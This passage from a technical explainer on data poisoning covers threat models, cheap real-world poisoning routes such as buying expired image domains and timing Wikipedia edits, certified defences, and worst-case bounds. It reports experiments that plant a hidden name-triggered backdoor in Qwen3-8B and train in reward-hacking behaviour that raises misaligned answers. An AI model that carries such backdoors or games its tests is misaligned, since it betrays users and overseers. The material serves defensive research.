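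Wang and Feizi tested this defence on sorting HuffPost headlines into 41 categories, using 191,939 headlines published between 2012 and 2017. Even without poisoning, a single model trained on the latest month chose the right category only 54% of the time. A vote among 24 monthly models was provably correct for a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months in advance or lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

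A patient attacker can get around a time limit with very little data. One poisoned headline a month for two years is only 24 of roughly 65,000 headlines, but those 24 reach all 24 models. The guarantee also assumes that attackers can put a particular date on an example only by being active on that date.

### What the attacker knows

A guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, so many proofs assume a very well-informed attacker. In Sosnin and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the training data, their order, the training settings and the model's parameters at every step. In the definition of targeted-poisoning risk, the attacker can also know the test input.

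Keeping the learner's random choices secret can help a great deal, as in the earlier example of a learner that trains on 100 examples drawn from a million. Gao and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose the learner draws k of its m training examples at random, and b of the m are poisoned. Each poisoned example has a chance of k/m of being in the draw. The chance that at least one is in it cannot exceed the sum of these b chances, which is kb/m. Therefore

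the probability that the draw misses every poisoned example ≥ 1 − kb/m.

When it does, the learner trains on exactly the examples the same draw would have taken from the clean dataset, so the attack has no effect.

A larger draw usually gives a better model but is more likely to include poison. Gao and colleagues set k to √(m/b), which limits the chance of a poisoned draw to √(b/m). In the earlier example, with 100 poisoned examples, this gives the draw of 100 and the risk of at most 1%. Drawing 1,000 would raise the limit to 10%. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, the formula gives k = 10 however large the training set is, which is too few examples for most tasks. The method therefore requires the attacker's budget to grow more slowly than the dataset.

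This guarantee applies to one training run. If the poisoned examples stay in the dataset and the company retrains 100 times with a fresh draw each time, a 1% risk per run becomes a 63% chance of at least one poisoned draw. The guarantee also fails if the company publishes its random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. For that case, Gao and colleagues use a different learner, which divides the data into parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of the models.

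### Does it help the attacker to see the data?

An oblivious attacker changes the source of the data before anyone draws a sample from it, as in Huber's contamination model. An adaptive attacker sees the sample before deciding what to change.

Blanc and Valiant illustrate the difference with a fair coin and an attacker who may change half of the tosses. After seeing the tosses, an adaptive attacker can change all the heads or all the tails, whichever are fewer. The learner then receives only heads or only tails, each with probability 1/2. No oblivious attacker can produce this pattern, because the tosses of a rigged coin are still independent. But an oblivious attacker can make the coin always land heads or always land tails. The adaptive attack has the same result as choosing between these two oblivious attacks at random. Its success rate is therefore the average of theirs, so at least one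 of them does at least as well.

Blanc and Valiant proved that something similar holds in general if the learner trains on a random subset of its data. For a learner that trains on n examples, it is enough to draw them from a sample whose size is on the order of

n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴,

where d is the largest number of values an example can have after the attack and ε is the allowed difference in success rates. For removal, d is 2, because an example either stays or disappears. The theorem implies that keeping the dataset secret gives little protection that random subsampling could not also provide. As in Gao and colleagues' argument, the attacker must not know which subset the learner will draw. The required sample can be enormous, since n⁴ is already a trillion when n is 1,000.

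Some tasks require more examples when the attacker is adaptive, meaning it can see the sample. Suppose a learner has to judge whether a source produces a million equally likely values or only 100,000. Among 5,000 draws, it can expect about 12 repeated pairs in the first case and about 125 in the second. An adaptive attacker can hide this difference by deleting the repeats, which takes at most about 2.5% of the examples. An oblivious attacker does not know which examples will repeat, so it cannot target them. For a source with up to m possible values, Blanc and Valiant proved that estimating the number of values takes roughly √m examples under oblivious removal and roughly m under adaptive removal.

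The gap between oblivious and adaptive attackers also exists for added data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) studies how many examples are needed to test whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero. According to Blanc and Valiant's summary, for some versions of this task n examples are enough against an oblivious attacker who adds data, but an adaptive one raises the requirement to about n^(4/3). If n is 1,000, that is about 10,000 examples. The 2023 paper also gives strong evidence that the gap disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

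*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) had proved the equivalence for added data, but it fails when an example can take infinitely many values. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a class of distributions that is learnable despite oblivious additions, but for which no amount of data lets a learner keep its error within a fixed multiple of the attacker's budget when the additions are adaptive. The construction converts a removal attack into an addition attack. If deleting certain points would make samples from one distribution look like samples from another, an attacker can instead add such points to samples from the other distribution.

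Blanc and Valiant also show that malicious noise is equivalent to adding data, even though the attacker knows the earlier examples. So the large gap between malicious and nasty noise for efficient learners comes mainly from the nasty attacker's ability to remove chosen examples.

### Attackers who react during training

Some systems keep learning while people use them, for example from users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. An attacker can then choose each new poisoned example based on how the model has changed. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) call such an attacker "dynamic" and one who poisons the dataset once, before training, "static".

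A small example shows how an attacker can do more damage by reacting to the learner. A learner estimates a quantity whose true value is 0. It starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new reading. The first reading is clean and is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the estimate becomes −0.5 or 0.5. The attacker supplies the second reading, which must lie between −1 and 1. A dynamic attacker supplies −1 if the estimate is −0.5 and 1 if it is 0.5, so the estimate always ends up 0.75 from the truth. An attacker who must choose before the first reading arrives does best by picking either −1 or 1. The estimate then ends up 0.75 or 0.25 from the truth with equal probability, an average of 0.5.

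An attacker who knows all the clean data and random choices in advance can simulate the training and plan every step, so they gain nothing by adapting to the model during training. Sosnin and colleagues' guarantees therefore also cover attackers who do adapt.

Bose and colleagues prove limits for the case in which the future is uncertain. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned example with a fixed probability. Write θ for the model's current state and θ′ for its next state, and let λ be any function that assigns a number to each state. In the long run, the average change in λ is zero, so adding that change to the loss does not alter the average loss. This gives

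long-run average loss ≤ the largest value of [loss at θ + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ)],

where the maximum is over all states and all poisoned examples that the attacker may send.

For example, suppose the true value is 0, every clean reading is exactly 0, and 1% of readings are poisoned and can be up to 10 away from 0. The learner moves its estimate θ a fraction s of the way towards each reading, and the loss is |θ|, the estimate's distance from 0. Let λ(θ) = |θ|/s. The expected distance after the next step is at most (1 − s)|θ| + s × 1% × 10, so the expected change in λ is at most −|θ| + 0.1. Adding the loss |θ| to this bound gives a limit of 0.1 for any dynamic attacker. The limit is exact because an attacker who always sends 10 reaches it.

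Bose and colleagues worked out certified limits on the damage from poisoning for estimating means and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes, with poisoning probabilities from 1% to 5%. The losses stayed below the certified limits under every attack they tried. They leave deep networks to future work.

### What justifies an assumed budget?

A proof for a budget of 1% is of little use for judging a real system unless there is reason to think attackers cannot change more. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how much an outsider could change and what it would cost. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. When the domain that hosts an image expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image.

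In August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Carlini and colleagues estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists, would have cost $60. They note that 0.01% is often enough for existing attacks on uncurated datasets.

The buyer can change the images but not the captions, which is an unlimited ε with ν = 0 in Sosnin and colleagues' notation. The attack can also get around a time-based budget, because a newly poisoned image carries an old date if the dataset dates images by when their addresses first entered the list.

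Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the site's official snapshots, which many developers use as training data, were made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the false text would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer corrected the live page.

These prices show that an attacker could afford to poison at least that much data, but they set no upper limit. That has to come from controls on how data enter the training set. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that users can discard files that do not match. This check turns a replacement attack into a removal attack, because the owner of an expired domain could still remove the old images but could no longer insert new ones. It also discards clean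 images that a website has merely resized. For Wikipedia, they suggest copying articles in random order, or giving volunteers enough time to correct them before a snapshot.

Government agencies have taken up some of these ideas. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, which announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance repeats the $60 figure and recommends hashes and secure records of where data came from, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*.

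Records of where training data came from could make an attacker's assumed budget easier to justify. Suppose 99% of a training set comes from sources that an attacker could not have altered, and the remaining 1% comes from an open forum. The records then support a budget of 1%, provided that they are complete and nobody can falsify them.

Insiders and hackers may be able to add more poisoned data than a definition assumes. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. Without one, an insider could add large amounts of data that nobody knows about, and an assumed limit of 1% would have no basis. The note also considers attackers who use a copy of the half-trained model to design harmful examples that look innocent. A complete record would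 contain these examples, but someone would still have to recognise them as poison.

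## Against which dataset is the damage measured?

The attack classes above all describe changes to a clean dataset. A company that suspects poisoning usually has only the dataset it received, so it cannot train a model on the clean version to measure the damage. Definitions of resilience differ in which dataset they measure damage against, and that choice determines what a defender can conclude.

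### Five baselines

The simplest baseline is one fixed clean dataset. Sosnin and colleagues use it in their exact certification, which finds the most harm anyone could do by changing a given "original dataset". This helps a company that trusts its current data and wants to know what would happen if someone tampered with it before training. The answer may not carry over to other data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang found that their film review dataset was much easier to poison than their digit dataset.

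Learning theory usually treats the clean dataset as a random draw from a distribution. In Gao and colleagues' definition of learnability, the targeted-poisoning risk must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw. A company can use such a guarantee as a forecast before it collects any data. But if δ is 1%, the risk may exceed ε for as many as one dataset in 100, and the company can't tell from the guarantee whether its own dataset is one of these. The forecast also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the clean training data.

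A stricter guarantee covers every possible dataset. Differential privacy, a standard developed to protect personal data, has this form. It requires that

P(A(D₁) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D₂) ∈ R) + δ

for every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one example, and for every set R of possible models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one example can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. A defender can rely on this without looking at the data at all.

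The drawback is that the limit must hold for even the most fragile dataset. Over all sets of seven readings in a fixed range, the mean has a much better limit than the median because of datasets like the earlier 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100. Yet replacing one of the instrument readings does not move their median. Sosnin and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that protect privacy by adding noise to predictions. Noise scaled to the worst dataset can make predictions needlessly inaccurate on a stable one, so they measure the predictions' sensitivity on the dataset at hand.

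*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) starts from the received dataset and considers every original dataset that an attacker could have altered to produce it. Balcan and colleagues also define their robustly-reliable learner in terms of the received dataset. With this baseline, a defender can draw conclusions about a model already in use and is certain to have the required data.

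The last baseline is the best achievable model. For tasks in which no rule is perfect, Gao and colleagues suggest requiring that the error under attack be at most ε above the lowest error of any rule in the class H. If the best spam filter in H misclassifies 3% of emails and ε is 2%, a customer knows that the trained filter misclassifies at most 5% under attack. The customer can't tell how much of that error the attacker caused, since too little training data would also raise it.

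Gao and colleagues consider instead comparing the learner with the best learner under the same attack, but call this "arguably unnatural" because the best learner could depend on the distribution. It could then output the best rule in H whatever its training data, so poisoning would not affect it. If learners must choose their rule from H, the two benchmarks are therefore the same.

### From the received dataset back to the clean one

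A proof about the received dataset can reveal what the clean dataset would have produced. Write S for the received dataset and D for the unknown clean one. Suppose someone proves that, for a given input x,

A(D″)(x) = A(S)(x) for every dataset D″ within k changes of S.

If the attacker made at most k changes, then the clean dataset D, which nobody has seen, is within k changes of S, so the proof covers it. Therefore A(D)(x) = A(S)(x), which means that training on D would have given the same prediction.

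This works only if the proof also covers the reverse of the attacker's change. Replacements and label flips can each be reversed by another change of the same kind. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) measure the distance between two datasets by counting the examples that appear in only one of them, so the distance is the same in either direction. Their certificates, which come from a vote among models, hold for any training set, so they apply whether one starts from the clean dataset or the received one.

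If the attacker can only add examples, the proof has to cover removing examples from the training set. Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 points on a line, each white or black. Their learner splits the line at 10. Seven of the nine points at or below 10 are white, so it labels the input 5 white. If any two of the 13 points are removed, no split is better than 10, and at least five-sevenths of the points on the left are still white. The learner therefore labels the input white on all 92 datasets with up to two points missing. If an attacker added at most two of the points, the clean dataset is one of those 92. Drews and colleagues used the same approach to prove that a decision tree would still recognise one handwritten seven if an attacker had contributed up to 192 training images, more than 1% of the total.

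A proof that covers only further additions would not help here. The filter described earlier blocks any phrase that occurs in at least five spam emails. If exactly five spam emails in the received dataset contain "invoice", the filter will keep blocking that word no matter how many emails anyone adds, even though the attacker may have added all five.

The argument also works for numerical estimates. Suppose the received dataset is 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, and an attacker has replaced at most two of the seven readings. Two replacements can shift the median by at most two places in the sorted list, so the clean median lies between 4 and 6. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Oja, 2005) gives the corresponding relation between a received median and the clean readings. The mean is much less informative. If readings can be any number, a single replacement can make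 the received mean useless for estimating the clean one. If readings cannot be negative, a received mean of 5 still implies that the smallest clean reading was at most 35, even if the attacker replaced six of the seven.

When the learner is randomised, the two training runs being compared make the same random choices. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples before training and fixing the random seeds, so the model depends only on which examples are in the dataset. If the training order matters, each poisoned example must also take the same place in the order as the clean example it replaces.

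A defender with a trusted test set can use these individual guarantees to limit the possible loss of accuracy. If 900 of 1,000 test predictions are the same for every training dataset within k changes of S, the models trained on the clean and received datasets give the same predictions on at least those 900. Their accuracies on the test set therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points.

### Why a limit computed from clean data does not help

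Steinhardt and colleagues' method takes the clean dataset as an input and calculates how much damage added poison could do. This is useful for choosing a defence during development, when a clean dataset may be available. Someone who has only the received dataset cannot substitute it for the clean one, because the method would then treat the attacker's labels as correct.

Suppose ten clean emails about an unpaid toll are labelled spam, and an attacker adds 30 similar emails labelled legitimate. A model that calls all such emails legitimate is wrong on only 25% of the received examples but on all ten clean ones.

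Trusted test labels remove this problem, but a limit on the worst possible loss still points the wrong way. Suppose the received model makes 6% errors on trusted test emails, and a proof shows that no dataset within k changes of the received one gives more than 9%. The clean model might still have made no errors at all, in which case the attack has already cost 6 percentage points. The defender needs to know how much better the model could have been:

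degradation ≤ L(A(S)) − the smallest value of L(A(D″)) over all D″ within k changes of S.

If a proof shows that none of these datasets gives an error below 4%, the attack has cost at most 2 percentage points.

### Learners that ignore their data

By the general definition, a filter that labels every email legitimate does not degrade under any attack. The breakdown point in statistics has the same problem. Oja points out that a "stupid" constant estimate, which gives the same number whatever the data, has the highest possible breakdown point.

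Xuming He (2005), in another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows that a small modification makes any estimate unbreakable in this sense. With n readings, the modification replaces any estimate above n with n and any estimate below −n with −n. The mean of seven readings then stays between −7 and 7, so it never goes to infinity, but one false reading can still move it from 5 to −7. Xuming He advises remembering the spirit of the definition, not its letter.

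*Breakdown and Groups* proposes comparing breakdown points only among equivariant estimates. For a measure of location, this means adding 3 to every reading must add 3 to the estimate. The median and the ordinary mean meet this requirement, but the constant and He's modified mean do not.

Oja suggests a different definition, under which an estimate breaks down once the set of values an attacker can produce no longer depends on the clean data. A constant estimate breaks down before anyone changes a reading, because its value never depends on the data. He's modified mean breaks down after one replacement, because the attacker can then produce any value from −7 to 7 whatever the other readings are. The ordinary mean also breaks down after one replacement.

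For classifiers, certified accuracy avoids part of the problem by counting only correct predictions that poisoning provably cannot change. But if 90% of all email is legitimate, a filter that labels everything legitimate has a certified accuracy of 90% at any poisoning budget. Reporting certified accuracy separately for spam and legitimate email reveals the failure, because the filter scores 0% on spam.

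### The cost of the defence and the harm of the attack

Less extreme defences also lose some accuracy in exchange for stability. Write A₀ for ordinary training and A for training with the defence. The total loss compared with ordinary training on clean data has two parts:

L(A(S)) − L(A₀(D)) = [L(A(D)) − L(A₀(D))] + [L(A(S)) − L(A(D))].

The first bracket is the error the defence adds on clean data, and the second is the harm from the attack. Suppose an attack raises a filter's error from 2% to 20% without the defence, and from 7% to 8% with it. The defence cuts the harm from 18 percentage points to 1, but it adds 5 points of error even when nobody attacks. If this attack is the only threat, the defence lowers average error when more than about 29% (5/17) of training runs are attacked.

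Levine and Feizi's defence against label flips classified over 93% of test images of handwritten digits correctly without poisoning, and more than half of them were provably safe against over 600 flips. An earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues classified fewer than 60% correctly without poisoning.

*SAGE* (2026) removes suspected poison using a few examples already verified as clean or poisoned. It aims for accuracy close to that of training on the original clean dataset. If it falls short, the accuracy gap alone does not show whether it discarded too many good examples or left too much poison in.

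### When clean data makes poison stronger

The clean dataset also affects how much harm a given set of poisoned examples can do. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make the poison more harmful, an effect they named after the homeopathic belief that dilution strengthens a remedy. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that clean data instead dilutes the poison in larger models, which train on more data.

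They told Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the model on these examples and asked it everyday questions. None of the answers were in German, although earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data written by a copy of itself, an effect known as subliminal learning.

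Clarke and colleagues next added number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists added, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for anyone else, so the name had become a backdoor trigger.

Adding data also makes training longer, but longer training does not explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave a rate of 0%, and 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data gave at most 4.0%. The clean lists also had to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues used general instructions and answers instead, the rate was 0%.

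Another experiment kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0% when no examples were poisoned, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were, and fell back to 0% when all were. The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs gave only 36.7% with 30% poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned.

The effect is not limited to subliminal learning or to language models. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and fine-tuned a small digit classifier on them together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, the classifier called 9.8% of them "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the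 kind of clean data mattered, not just the amount.

A third experiment used examples of "reward hacking", in which a model games the test it is supposed to pass, each with an instruction asking for it. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When ordinary answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% with the reward-hacking instruction but stayed at 4.5% with the normal one.

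### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always occurs together with the trigger (the name Michael), so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Let t be the part of the trait that it attributes to the task and g the part that it attributes to the trigger. Scale the trait so that t + g = 1 would fit the poisoned examples perfectly. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model chooses t and g to minimise

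n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g².

Here a and c are the penalties on the two parts, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. A clean example shows the task without German, so it counts against a large t. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a much weaker signal to the network than a whole task. Attributing the German to the task therefore carries a smaller penalty than attributing it to the name.

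Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives

n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)t = c·g.

This expresses both t and the unexplained part 1 − t − g as multiples of g. Since the three parts add up to 1,

g = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

Everyday questions from Michael contain the trigger but not the task, so only g affects the answers. The table uses Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

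| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Part attributed to the trigger (g) | German answers to Michael in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |

The last two columns should rise and fall together, but their values need not match, because g is not a rate of German answers. In the first row, the model links 96% of the trait to the task. It has learned something like "number lists go with German", which has no visible effect when the user asks for a story. The 100,000 clean lists rule out this explanation, leaving the name as the remaining one.

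The formula also implies that g cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) for any amount of clean data, so a high g requires enough poison to start with. This fits the experiments, where, with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned examples had no effect and 1,500 gave a German rate of 70.0%.

Measurements of the model's internal state also support the explanation. After training on poisoned examples alone, that state shifted slightly towards German for every name. After training on the mixture, it shifted about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for other names. Clarke and colleagues made the main measurements on only two fine-tuned models.

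Some results do not fit the formula. It predicts that poisoned examples alone will have almost no effect, however many there are, but 200,000 of them made a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, answer Michael in German every time. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the effect, apparently because many of the small batches used in training then contained no poison. The formula does not account for batches, so it cannot reproduce this.

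It is also unclear how common the effect is outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned datasets themselves and tested two small language models and one small image classifier. They did not test pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) or full fine-tuning of larger models. A dataset of risky financial advice did not show the effect, because the poisoned examples were harmful on their own.

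Even so, the experiments show that the damage from the same poisoned examples depends on the clean dataset D. The worst-case degradation W also depends on D. A company that fine-tunes a model on a purchased dataset and finds nothing wrong has tested that dataset only on its own, not in combination with other data. A certificate for the purchased data would not cover the combination either, unless its attack class included all the clean examples that the company later adds.

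Testing a defence at a given budget requires trying smaller attacks too. An attacker allowed to replace all 30,000 examples can choose to replace only 30% of them, so a larger budget never lowers W. A tester who always uses the whole budget would measure 0% German answers and miss the attack that produced 58.7%.

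## How can one prove a limit on the damage to a trained model?

Trying every attack is usually impossible, so a proof has to use an upper bound on the worst-case degradation W that is easier to calculate than W. One way to find such a bound is to use the fact that training has minimised the finished model's loss. Another is to follow the training and work out which models an attacker could have produced at each step.

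### A game with an outlier filter

Steinhardt and colleagues took the first approach in 2017. They model poisoning as a game that starts with n clean examples drawn at random. The attacker sees these and adds εn examples, where ε is the poisoned fraction, so with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.3 the attacker adds 300. The defender trains on the combined data, and the attacker tries to maximize the resulting test loss. The attacker knows the defender's whole method but cannot change or remove the clean examples.

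Because a single extreme example can sometimes change a model arbitrarily, the defender first filters the data. The examples that pass the filter form a set F. Steinhardt and colleagues combine two rules. The "sphere" rule discards an example that lies too far from the centre of its class. The "slab" rule measures this distance only along the line joining the two class centres, so it discards an email labelled spam that lies far towards the legitimate side.

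The defender then fits a linear classifier, which gives each input a score and chooses the class by the score's sign. Training minimises the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − s),

where s is the score if the true class is the positive one, and minus the score otherwise. A confident correct answer (s = 1 or more) has a loss of 0, a hesitant one with s = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and a confident mistake with s = −2 has a loss of 3. Every mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate. A limit on the loss is therefore also a limit on the share of errors.

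### From the test loss to a limit that can be calculated

The aim is to limit the test loss of the model that the defender ends up with, whatever the attacker adds. Steinhardt and colleagues get there in three steps:

1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training examples. The two are roughly equal if the training set is large enough.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
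3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean examples, including those that the filter would discard. This should change little if the filter is not too strict.

The defender's model now minimises exactly the total that step 2 produced. The worst case of that total is the minimax loss:

M is the maximum, over all poisoned sets P in F, of the minimum, over all models θ, of the total loss of θ on the clean data and P, divided by n.

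This still involves every possible P. But suppose someone picks a model θ in advance. The minimum over all models cannot be higher than the loss of this particular one. The worst P for a fixed θ is also easy to describe, because the attacker should put all εn examples at the admitted point where θ has the highest loss. Therefore M ≤ U(θ), where

U(θ) = the average clean loss of θ + ε × the largest loss of θ at any point in F.

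Every choice of θ gives a valid limit on M, and the best limit comes from the θ with the smallest U.

Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 at every point the filter admits. With 30% poison, U = 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, which limits the error to about 8%. If the filter admitted a point with a loss of 5, 3% poison would be enough to raise U to 0.17.

### How the same calculation produces an attack

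Steinhardt and colleagues search for a small U with an algorithm that improves θ in rounds. Each round finds the admitted point where the current model has the highest loss, calculates U, and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that point. The points from all the rounds form a poisoned dataset that can be tried as an attack.

The seven instrument readings used earlier (4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6) can illustrate this. Let the loss be the distance between θ and a reading, which the median minimises. The attacker may add two readings, and the filter admits anything from 0 to 10. A simplified run starts at θ = 4, where the average clean loss is 1. The admitted reading with the highest loss is 10, with a loss of 6, so U(4) = 1 + (2/7) × 6 ≈ 2.71. The run adds a 10 to the attack and moves θ up to 5. The average clean loss is now 4/7, and 0 and 10 tie for the highest loss at 5,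 so U(5) = 4/7 + (2/7) × 5 = 2. The run then adds a second 10 to the attack.

Training on all nine readings gives a median of 5 and a total loss of 14, or 2 after dividing by n = 7. The attack reaches the limit, so M is exactly 2.

However, the median has not moved, and the average clean loss is still 4/7, or 0.57. The remaining 1.43 is the loss on the two false readings, which step 2 added. The limit is close to the real damage only if the model fits the poison.

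Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the attack and the limit converge whenever the loss is convex, which means that its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys. The gap between them is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its successive models did, on average, than the best single model in hindsight. With suitable settings, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of poisoned examples, since the algorithm runs one round for each. The theorem determines M to within this gap, but someone still has to train on the poisoned dataset and measure the test error to learn how much harm the attack does.

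### Why some datasets are easier to defend

The limits of 7% and 10% mentioned earlier come from an ideal filter that uses the true class centres. The error under attack was at most 4%. Steinhardt and colleagues tested this filter on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens and 1,800 images of dogs and fish. Unless there was little poison, the model fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly, so the loss added in step 2 was small.

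On the ones and sevens, the algorithm's attack placed most of its examples around a single point at the edge of what the filter accepts. Two more conventional attacks did less damage. Copying clean examples with the wrong label was too weak, and an attack that gradually adjusts the poisoned examples to raise the test loss seemed to get stuck. Testing with only those two attacks would have underestimated the harm.

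Text was much harder to defend. The film review dataset had 25,000 reviews with 89,527 different words. The 3% poison that nearly doubled the error amounted to 750 reviews, each of which had to pass the ideal filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many words that have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words let more kinds of reviews pass the filter without moving the two classes further apart, so an attacker has more possible poison to choose from.

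The limits for text were also further above the damage that the attacks caused. A real review contains each word a whole number of times, but the limit was calculated as if a review could contain fractions of words. The limit is still valid, because fractions give the attacker extra options, but some of the damage it allows for may be impossible with real text.

### When the attacker can move the filter

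When the defender estimates the centres from the received data, the attacker can shift them. Suppose ten clean spam emails have an average position of 0 on some scale, and the filter admits anything within 2 of the centre. If the centre stayed fixed, the attacker could place poisoned emails no further out than 2. But six poisoned emails at position x move the centre to 6x/16, so they pass the filter as long as x − 6x/16 is at most 2, which allows x to be as large as 3.2.

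The slab rule has another weakness when the data has many dimensions. Poisoned examples can pull one centre sideways, which tilts the line between the centres. The filter then measures distance in the wrong direction and accepts points far outside the original slab.

Such an attack with 30% poison produced the 40% error mentioned earlier on the ones and sevens, and raised the error on the dogs and fish from 1% to 22%. The ones and sevens were still safe with at most 5% poison, and the highest training loss was then 0.12.

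The calculation is also less reliable for this filter. The attacker's best choice is no longer a single point, because the poisoned examples affect which other examples the filter admits. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four points are enough for a two-class linear classifier, but they must search for how much poison to put at each by trying random combinations, which may miss the worst one. The theorem that the attack's damage and the proved limit converge no longer applies either. Later attacks broke other outlier filters too.

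### When the approximations fail

Even with the ideal filter, the limits of 7% and 10% are approximate because of steps 1 and 3.

Step 1 fails when the model overfits, meaning that it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An attacker could try to cause this. Steinhardt and colleagues guard against it by restricting the size of the model's parameters. A theorem they cite says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training and test losses of every allowed model then differ by at most

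B × [√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))],

where B is the largest score that any allowed model can give. For 13,007 images and δ = 1%, this is about 0.03 × B. If scores cannot exceed 1, a fully rigorous limit would be about 3 percentage points higher. If they can reach 10, the allowance is 0.31, several times the 7% limit itself.

Step 3 fails when the filter discards clean examples that matter. Suppose 2% of legitimate emails are receipts with an unusual layout, and the filter removes all of them because they lie far from the centre. The real model is then trained without any receipts and may block them all. The calculation assumes a model trained with the receipts included, so it can miss this error.

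Neither approximation helps with neural networks, whose loss is not convex. The argument assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss. With a non-convex loss, an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum and keep it there. Steinhardt and colleagues say their method could still generate candidate attacks on such models, but its upper limits would no longer be valid.

### Following every step of training

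Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The model has parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and training changes them in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then updates each parameter:

new value = old value − learning rate × average gradient over the batch.

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate, after each training step, an interval for every parameter that contains all the values any attack in the class could give it. The final intervals therefore contain every model an attacker can produce, so the worst loss of any model within them limits the damage. This works for existing training methods and does not require finding the lowest loss.

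For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ estimates a quantity from four readings: 4, 5, 5 and 6. The gradient for a reading x is θ − x, the learning rate is 0.5, and θ starts at 3. The attacker may shift one reading by up to 1.

On clean data, the four gradients are −1, −2, −2 and −3. Their average is −2, so θ moves to 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The attacker can change the sum of the gradients by at most 1 in either direction, so the average lies between −2.25 and −1.75. After the first step, θ therefore lies between 3.875 and 4.125.

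For the second step, both θ and one of the readings are uncertain. At θ = 3.875 the clean gradients add up to −4.5, and at θ = 4.125 they add up to −3.5. With another 1 in either direction for the attacker, the average lies between −1.375 and −0.625. The lower end of the new interval combines the lowest θ with the highest gradient, and the upper end does the reverse:

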